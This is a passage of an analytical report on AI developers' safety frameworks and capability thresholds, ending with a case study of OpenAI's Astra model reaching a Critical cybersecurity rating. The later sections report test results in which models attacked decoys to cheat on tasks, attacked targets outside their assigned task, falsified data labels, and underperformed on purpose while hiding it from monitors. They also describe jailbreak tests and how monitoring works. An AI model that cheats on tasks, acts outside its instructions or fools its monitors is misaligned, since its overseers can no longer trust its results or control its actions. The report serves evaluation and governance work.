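Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. People had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research, and METR had its own test results. This evidence was better than the survey, but much of it existed only because the model was already public, so Anthropic couldn't have used it to decide whether to release the model.

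The review itself was not fully independent. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it neither did so nor removed anything.

### Twice the earlier pace

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published by August, concluded that the automated-research threshold still hadn't been met, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

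METR read both versions of Anthropic's Risk Report and, from a figure in the private one, calculated a factor of 1.97, which rounds to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. A plausible crossing would have been enough under the rule that Anthropic applied to biology in 2025, but the newer policy requires the company to determine that the threshold has been met.

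METR then studied the pace of Anthropic's research more closely. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
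|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the speedup (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

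The public data alone support a weaker conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 only when it included recent internal models. METR also had evidence that it considered stronger than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of it to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The policy compares the current pace with the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without significant help from AI. METR's baseline isn't quite the same, so a result of 1.9 doesn't settle whether the threshold has been met. Cotra, who hadn't seen the redacted material, still concluded that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

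Anthropic announced its own conclusion in the documents it filed with regulators before selling shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build next, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model itself didn't appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

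The two statements are compatible, because the policy covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it observes. This is sensible, since a benchmark trend shows faster research only after the research has produced better models, and a company that waits for the trend will always be late. However, outsiders have very little information to check a forecast against. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

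If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold, it classes the model as "highly capable" and must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review at any time.

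It isn't clear that the November statement is enough to require a review. The definition of "highly capable" applies to particular models, but Anthropic based its determination on future models and the overall pace of progress, and it had just concluded that its newest model probably hadn't crossed the threshold. Read narrowly, the rule wouldn't require a review until Anthropic concluded that a specific model had crossed, which would defeat much of the purpose of acting on a forecast. Anthropic has said it is still evaluating the implications, and its next Risk Report is due by February 2027.

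### Fixed numbers and judgement

Anyone with the data can check a result against a fixed number, and a company can't easily explain away an inconvenient result. But a company can train its models to do well or badly on whichever benchmark counts, or choose the analysis that gives the answer it wants. Estimates of the acceleration run from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method can decide whether a threshold of 2 counts as crossed. Fixed numbers also go out of date. Anthropic's sixfold buffer lasted about a year, and its tests of autonomous work stopped being informative once models reached the top scores. Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

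Using judgement makes it possible to consider evidence that no single test covers, but whoever decides can bias the conclusion, even unintentionally. The February survey is the clearest example, because its wording, answer options and follow-up questions all made a reassuring result more likely. The public wording in August gave the central estimate accurately but left readers more confident than its writers were.

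Anthropic's judgement has sometimes gone against the company's interests, however. Claude Opus 4 scored below the 2.8 limit, and Anthropic applied protections to it anyway. In November 2026, the company declared a threshold met before any current model had clearly crossed it. Anthropic would have acted later in both cases if it had followed the numbers alone.

This suggests using numbers as a minimum. A score above a preset level would require the company to act, and the company could use judgement to act sooner but not to delay. It would still need to replace outdated numbers, so the timing of changes would matter. Version 3.4, which narrowed the definition of dramatic acceleration, took effect on 8 July 2026, and the August Risk Report applied it to the models Anthropic had on 15 July. There is no evidence that the change altered the result. But METR thought it plausible that those models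 had crossed even the revised threshold, and a company in that position would be more convincing if it had settled the definition well before it knew how close its models were to meeting it.

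## What developers promise to do at each threshold

Once a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, it has to do something about it. For outsiders to hold the company to a promise, they need to know what triggers it, what the company will do and by when, who decides, which restrictions apply in the meantime, and what has to happen before normal work resumes. An invented promise about biological weapons could cover all six:

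| Part of the promise | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | In a planning trial, novices with the model score at least three times as high as novices with only the internet |
| Action | Add filters to the product and raise the security of the weights to a named standard |
| Deadline | Security within 60 days; filters before any release |
| Who decides | The head of safety, whom only the board can overrule |
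| In the meantime | Only 50 named employees may use the model, and training stops |
| Condition for resuming | Outside testers spend 500 hours trying to get dangerous help from the filtered model and fail |

Leaving out any one of these makes the promise much weaker. Without a deadline, a company could work on its filters for years and still claim to be keeping its word. Without interim restrictions, staff could keep using and training the model that crossed the threshold. Without a condition for resuming, the company can treat almost any improvement as enough, and it may hesitate to stop at all because nobody knows how long the stop would last.

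### Matching the response to the threat

The action also has to suit the danger. Developers mostly choose among six responses, and each has gaps.

| Response | Threat it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters | Customers who ask for dangerous help | Stolen or published weights; successful jailbreaks |
| Vetted access | Malicious strangers | Dishonest or hacked customers who passed the checks; theft |
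| Monitoring | Repeated misuse; agents that misbehave | Harm that happens before anyone reacts; copies running elsewhere |
| Protection of weights | Theft, including by the model itself | Misuse through the product |
| Delayed release | Misuse by the public | Theft, misuse by staff, and accidents inside the company |
| Halted training | Further growth in dangerous abilities | Theft or misuse of the weights that already exist |

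Filters and refusals do little against a thief who has the weights. Suppose that 60% of the risk from a model comes from people misusing the product and 40% from thieves using stolen weights. Filters that stop 95% of the misuse cut the total risk by 57% (0.95 × 60%). The company should then work on theft rather than filters, because perfecting the filters would remove only 3 more percentage points, while halving the risk from theft would remove 20.

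Anthropic reasoned in a similar way in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard for models that might help novices make biological weapons. It feared that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any question, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It therefore stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. Basing protections on the likeliest route to harm is reasonable, but a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the narrowed standard that same month.

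### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, has two threshold levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat.

| Category | High threshold | Duty at High | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before external release | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one with no human involvement |
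| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems alone, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Strong security | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months |

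OpenAI's duties at the High threshold depend on the threat a model poses. A model that is good at hacking might get around the systems meant to contain it, so OpenAI requires protection against the model itself before using it widely inside the company. A model that is good only at biology doesn't trigger that duty.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is very high. Its example is progress equal to the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. The company could therefore improve its models three times as fast as in 2024 without reaching Critical, unless it built a superhuman research scientist. Anthropic's comparable threshold requires only a doubling of the pace of progress, though against a different baseline.

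At Critical, in all three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is one of the firmest promises in any of these frameworks, because it applies even if nobody yet knows what the right protections are. The condition for resuming is less clear. The more natural reading is that OpenAI must meet the standards as well as write them, because the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Read alone, though, the condition would let work restart once the standards were written.

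In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the protections are good enough, but it can't block a release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The board is therefore the only check in the framework that doesn't answer to the chief executive, and it may act only after the decision.

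### What "sufficiently minimize" means

Almost everything in OpenAI's framework depends on the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which OpenAI doesn't define with a number. The Safety Advisory Group considers how capable the model is, what harm it could cause, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk other companies' models already pose. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes.

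To show that malicious users can't cause severe harm, staff have to address every plausible known route to that harm with at least one of three arguments. They can argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors would catch them before the harm became too great, or that only trustworthy people have access. To address the risk of misalignment, they might argue that the model can't act alone, reliably follows instructions, or can't reach anything it could damage.

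OpenAI suggests ways of testing each argument. Testers could measure how much effort it takes to jailbreak the filters and how quickly the company fixes a successful jailbreak. They could test bans by seeing how many new accounts they can open without being caught. They could test the monitoring of agents by training a deliberately hostile agent and checking how often the monitors detect it. These tests are more informative than OpenAI's earlier method of repeating the capability tests with the safeguards on, which OpenAI now calls flawed.

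OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented these changes as "stronger requirements" for minimizing risk. A critic replied in the online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards don't give any level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The critic is largely right about what outsiders can check, because OpenAI promises to set a pass mark for each safeguard but doesn't include the marks in the framework. OpenAI could therefore say it had sufficiently minimized the risk for two releases with very different chances of a successful jailbreak.

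OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators, is a little more demanding. In it, OpenAI promises to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. For example, if staff recorded that their reasoning depended on nobody finding a universal jailbreak, they would know to reopen the decision when somebody found one. The framework also covers smaller disasters. It includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

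### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's July 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep risk low.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, including filters, vetted exemptions, a continual search for jailbreaks, and security controls | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, through the product or stolen weights |
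| New chemical or biological weapons: a well-funded team could manage without rare, world-leading experts | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses; advise governments on detecting the most worrying routes to a weapon | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings: sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe is plausible | Describe the models' abilities, inclinations and monitoring in its Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that models won't carry out such sabotage |
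| Automated research | Run ambitious security projects; log and analyse all critical AI development; test alignment; improve its own search for jailbreaks; publish the findings | Make a strong argument that no user (even with a leading state's backing), insider or model is likely to cause a catastrophe |

For known weapons, Anthropic's plans differ little from the industry recommendation. Anthropic already has the protections and expects to keep meeting the recommendation, though it won't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. For automated research, the difference is much larger. The recommendation calls for roughly level 4 on the research institute RAND's five-level security scale, which should stop even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic plans research into "unprecedented levels of security" but doesn't promise to reach level 4. The recommendation would also restrict insiders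 so tightly that even the chief executive couldn't easily get round the rules on using the models. Anthropic plans to log what insiders do and have AI systems look for anything suspicious.

Anthropic declared in November that it had met this threshold, but its policy sets no deadline for the security projects or the logging. The company lists its public goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and says they are "not hard commitments", though it intends not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. Between Risk Reports, it must maintain the protections it has described or record any noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. Outsiders can therefore find out that a protection has lapsed, but possibly not until months later.

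Crossing a threshold also does not oblige Anthropic to stop work until the recommended protections are in place. It promises delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. Because its plan does not require a halt when a threshold is crossed, it sets no condition for resuming work. Anthropic's recommendations are more ambitious than anything OpenAI requires at High, but they do not commit Anthropic itself to act, whereas OpenAI promises to halt its own work at Critical.

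### Google's security levels

Google's current framework, version 3.1 of April 2026, explains more clearly than the others how each security recommendation follows from the threat. It uses RAND's security scale, with an extra level called 2+ to defend against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

For models that help with biological and similar weapons, Google recommends security level 2+. It argues that the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal one. Google recommends the same level for models that are good at hacking, although a state might well want to steal one. Its reasons are that defenders could use AI too and that stronger security would slow innovation. It recommends level 3 once AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 once a model can replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at a similar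 cost.

The argument about biological weapons has a weakness, because someone with few resources doesn't have to steal the weights if a more capable thief publishes or sells them. Google mentions leaks as a danger but bases the level on how skilled the likely beneficiaries are.

When a model reaches one of Google's critical capability levels, such as those for biological weapons or cyberattacks, staff have to prepare a safety case before releasing it. For automated research, they also need one for high-risk internal use. For misuse, Google requires safeguards such as filters and monitoring only for external release. Google can continue developing the model only if it reaches the recommended security level, judges its existing security adequate, or decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. This security condition is a weak promise because the company can replace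 the recommended level with its own judgement.

In 2026, Google also added lower "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe, so that it can respond in proportion to the risk. At a tracked level, staff assess the remaining risk but don't need a full safety case.

Google's framework is vaguest about who decides. An "appropriate governance function" must approve the remaining risk, but Google doesn't name a person or committee. When a model sets off an early alert, staff write a response plan. The plan usually includes protections, but it may instead just raise the level that triggers the alert if Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the real threshold. Raising that level makes sense if it was set too low, but it would be more reassuring if someone outside the team that built the model had to agree.

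### A developer that publishes weights

Publishing a model's weights makes most of the six responses impossible. The developer can't vet the people who download the weights or filter and monitor how they use them, and protecting the weights from theft no longer serves a purpose. Apart from any safeguards built into the model, the developer's only strong protection is not publishing the weights.

Meta said in April 2026 that the standards in its new framework apply to its most advanced models whether or not it publishes their weights. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said in August that it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market at the time.

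Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its trigger on whether a model would contribute substantially to a particular catastrophic outcome. Staff work out how someone might bring about that outcome, then judge the model's contribution. They usually test a version without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign a risk level, which determines what protections the model needs before Meta considers deploying it. Either of them can approve deployment or demand more tests. Naming the people responsible improves on Google's approach, though both work for the company that wants to release the model.

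If a model would contribute substantially to one of these scenarios, Meta will develop or deploy it only once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated". For a model with published weights, validation would have to include adversarial fine-tuning.

Meta promises to update its published safety report "promptly" if it changes a model from closed to open. A prompt update is enough for most changes, because the company can still act on what the new analysis finds. Publishing weights is irreversible, so the analysis can inform that decision only if Meta finishes it first. Meta does require an assessment of the remaining risk before deployment, but a firmer promise would explicitly require a new decision and a new report before a model moves from closed to open.

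### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research non-profit SaferAI, have made the most detailed comparison of these promises. They scored each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice from the existing frameworks on every criterion.

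| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (protections) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Low governance scores are the hardest for companies to excuse, because appointing a risk officer or hiring auditors requires no scientific breakthrough, and at least some companies had already promised most of what SaferAI was looking for. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The low scores for analysing risks are easier to understand, because even the companies' best practices combined reached only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

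Under the criteria, a good promise includes a measure of the danger, such as a score on a weapons test, and a measure of how well the protections work. If the danger reaches a set level, the protections have to reach a matching level. If they can't, the company should pause development or deployment until they do.

Most of the frameworks fell well short of this on pausing. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like stopping development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, but SaferAI's finding suggests that many of those conditions would be hard to enforce, because a company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing.

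The scores involve subjective judgement. They depend more on whether a company makes a commitment than on how good the commitment is, and they don't measure whether the company keeps it. A company that follows careful but unwritten rules would score badly. The scores also cover the frameworks as they stood before Anthropic, Google and Meta rewrote theirs in 2026, so Anthropic's 34% applies to an older policy. Stelling and colleagues concede that vague wording may be practical while the science is uncertain. They conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies improve their own methods than to holding them to account.

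### Specifying a response before the danger is understood

Companies can reasonably defend vague promises by arguing that nobody can choose the right protections for a model that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic used to list the controls it would require at each level, but found such lists "overly rigid" for future models. Instead, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. Google warns that it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific protections, based on the threats at that time. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training.

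Experience supports part of this defence. Filters that worked against the jailbreaks of 2023 could be useless against those of 2026, but a company that had promised them would still have to spend time on them. Staff might also assume the promised filters were enough and stop looking for new threats.

If a company doesn't choose its response in advance, it will have to choose under pressure. By then it has paid to train the model, customers may be waiting for it, and competitors may be about to release their own. The people deciding will know what each protection will cost but be unsure how much harm it would prevent, so even honest people may settle on the response that delays the product least. Outsiders also won't have a plan to object to until the decision has been made.

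The defence justifies leaving particular techniques unspecified, but not the rest of the promise. A company can commit to how well its filters must work without saying which filters it will use. For instance, it could require that a given number of skilled testers fail to get past them in a given number of hours. Anthropic has a roughly similar goal, which is for its own staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It can measure this whatever methods the staff use. A company can also set deadlines and interim restrictions, and name the people who will decide, without knowing anything about future models.

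A company that doesn't know what level of protection a model will need can still promise a default. In 2025, OpenAI didn't know what protections a model at its Critical threshold would need, but it promised to halt there until it did. Early alerts can also help. If a company had to specify its response when a model came near a threshold, it would know more about the danger than it did years earlier, and would be under less pressure than if it already had a finished model ready to sell. OpenAI already promises to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but it doesn't promise to publish the standard those safeguards must meet.

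If a strict default would stop a company's most important project for an unknown length of time, its leaders have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, or to rewrite the promise first. A more limited default would be easier to keep. For example, the company could halt further training and restrict the model to a small group while it prepared stronger protections. It would also help if whoever decides whether the model has crossed the threshold had nothing to lose from a halt.

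## OpenAI's Astra: a threshold crossed in 2026

OpenAI had to apply its promise about the Critical level for the first time in August 2026. Astra, a model it was still developing, did very well in several days of hacking tests. On 6 August, the company concluded from these results that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Twenty-seven days later, it released the model to its first outside customers.

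### From the first warning to release

When the warning came, OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. Immediately after the incident, it had stopped running its leading models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed these workloads one by one and restarted those it could secure. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference in early August that the company was slowing testing while it upgraded its security.

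In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI added controls for Astra itself. It paused any internal work with the model if that work didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluations.

On 18 August, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was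 stopping altogether.

These steps had different causes, and OpenAI's accounts vary a little. In August, it gave both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, it wrote that the two-week pause had followed the incident and was meant to harden the training systems. The September account is more specific about the pause and fits what OpenAI did during those two weeks.

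| Step | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopping models that could run code or reach the internet from research clusters | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring of training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring of all tool use by Astra | Possible Critical rating |
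| Encryption and tighter access for Astra's weights | Possible Critical rating |
| Longer hold on the largest training run | Apparently both |

OpenAI paused training across several models after an accident that had already harmed another company. In response to the test result alone, it stopped only the Astra work that failed the new requirements. This difference affects how much we can learn from the case about promises tied to thresholds.

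OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited group of organisations in its Daybreak programme, which gives vetted users more help with cybersecurity, got the model first. Paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that the head start was meant to give businesses time to fix vulnerabilities.

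### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results behind the rating. The main question was whether Astra could by itself find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. OpenAI thought the score might be too high, because Astra could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory instead.

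The company therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two flaws that nobody had reported. This test is better evidence than the perfect score, although both tests start from known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones.

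OpenAI's security experts tested that ability more directly. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections within 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. On the operating system, it took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

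The outside testing company Irregular also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. According to the system card, however, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

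Astra may not have met the threshold as written. The threshold requires "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's experts published successes against one browser and one operating system. Astra may also have fallen short if "hardened" means what Irregular meant by "fully hardened". OpenAI could have used this ambiguity to rate the model High and avoid the stricter duties. It chose the more cautious reading, which was sensible because the model had broken into a current browser without human guidance.

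OpenAI gave Astra lower ratings in the other two categories, treating it as High in biology and chemistry and judging it to be below High in AI self-improvement. On one biology test, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, which was below the alarm level of 80%. The figure rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success to get an upper bound, so the unadjusted score would have been falsely reassuring.

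### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's main figure for misuse comes from a jailbreak test in which Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals are 88 to 94% for Astra and 54 to 64% for Sol, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

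The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI had used other models to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise the attacks. The test also left out the filters and monitors around the public product. The remaining 8.5% is therefore how often one layer failed against difficult prompts, not how often real attackers would succeed.

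OpenAI also tested the layers together. Its automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them. Four private companies then looked for jailbreaks, with more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user would have. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure, which cover both how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks and how well the model still works afterwards.

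How much Astra helps depends heavily on who is asking. It completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real, with standard access, and 92% with the version of Daybreak for vetted defenders. In a separate, broader test, even these defenders got full help with only 3.5% of requests. Restricting access this way keeps a useful ability available to people who fix software, but it makes vetting customers and securing their accounts much more important.

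To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI placed a decoy in the surrounding test system, so a model could cheat by attacking the decoy instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in about 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. Both models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

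A rate of zero is encouraging, especially as OpenAI didn't train Astra on decoys like these. But the test used only two kinds of decoy, and a model may behave better than usual when it suspects it is being tested. In a simulation of ordinary coding work inside OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expanded the system card's warnings about these limits on 9 September, six days after the release.

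OpenAI intended monitoring to catch whatever training had missed. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring uses extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. This shows that OpenAI was willing to devote compute to monitoring, but it doesn't show how many problems the monitors catch.

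OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was often shorter and less likely to reveal misconduct. Monitors with access to its actions as well as its reasoning did much better, and they caught every attack on the decoys that OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out.

OpenAI tested whether it could detect deliberate underperformance. It told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do worse on WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and to conceal it. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect such behaviour if Astra tried it. Because Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't show that it underperforms on its own initiative. But it does weaken confidence in any low capability score,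 including those that put Astra below High in self-improvement.

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model can distort its test results, evaluators should find a way to overcome that or assume a cautious upper limit on its ability. Counting refusals as correct answers provides such a limit when a model refuses, but doesn't account for wrong answers it gives on purpose.

### What outsiders found

Several outside groups tested Astra before release. Their findings in the system card cover more than hacking ability.

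| Tester | What it tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Astra completed 9 of 10 long attack scenarios at least once, against 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SecureBio | Biology and its safeguards | The protected model refused 83% of requests it should refuse and allowed 95% of harmless ones |
| Four private companies | Jailbreaks | No jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria for severity |
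| Britain's AI Security Institute | Unauthorised actions and how easy Astra is to monitor | Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its task |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Few false data labels, but frequent awareness of being tested |

The most important qualification to OpenAI's decoy test comes from the British institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra went outside the task and attacked simulated targets such as open-source software projects. This happened in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, but real instructions are often incomplete.

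The institute couldn't tell how much these attacks depended on Astra's suspicion that the targets were fake. The results are less alarming if the model would attack only simulated targets. But the institute noted that in real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their instructions. A model that believes it is in a test could therefore still cause real harm.

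Apollo had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra's lower rate is hard to interpret because the model mentioned being tested in up to half of the samples across Apollo's evaluations. Apollo concluded that such low rates of misbehaviour, from so short a test, weren't substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

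### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

Compared with the April 2025 text of OpenAI's framework, the company's record is mixed.

| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did | Did it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Tightened controls on 7 August, before the formal rating | Yes |
| At Critical, halt further development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards and security | Paused work that failed stricter controls and continued some of the rest | Only if those controls count as the Critical standard |
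| Sufficiently minimise the risk during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring | Possibly, but there is no public pass mark |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced in August that it would revise the framework, then released Astra under the old text | No |
| Have the Safety Advisory Group make a recommendation before leaders decide | Did so, according to the system card | Yes |

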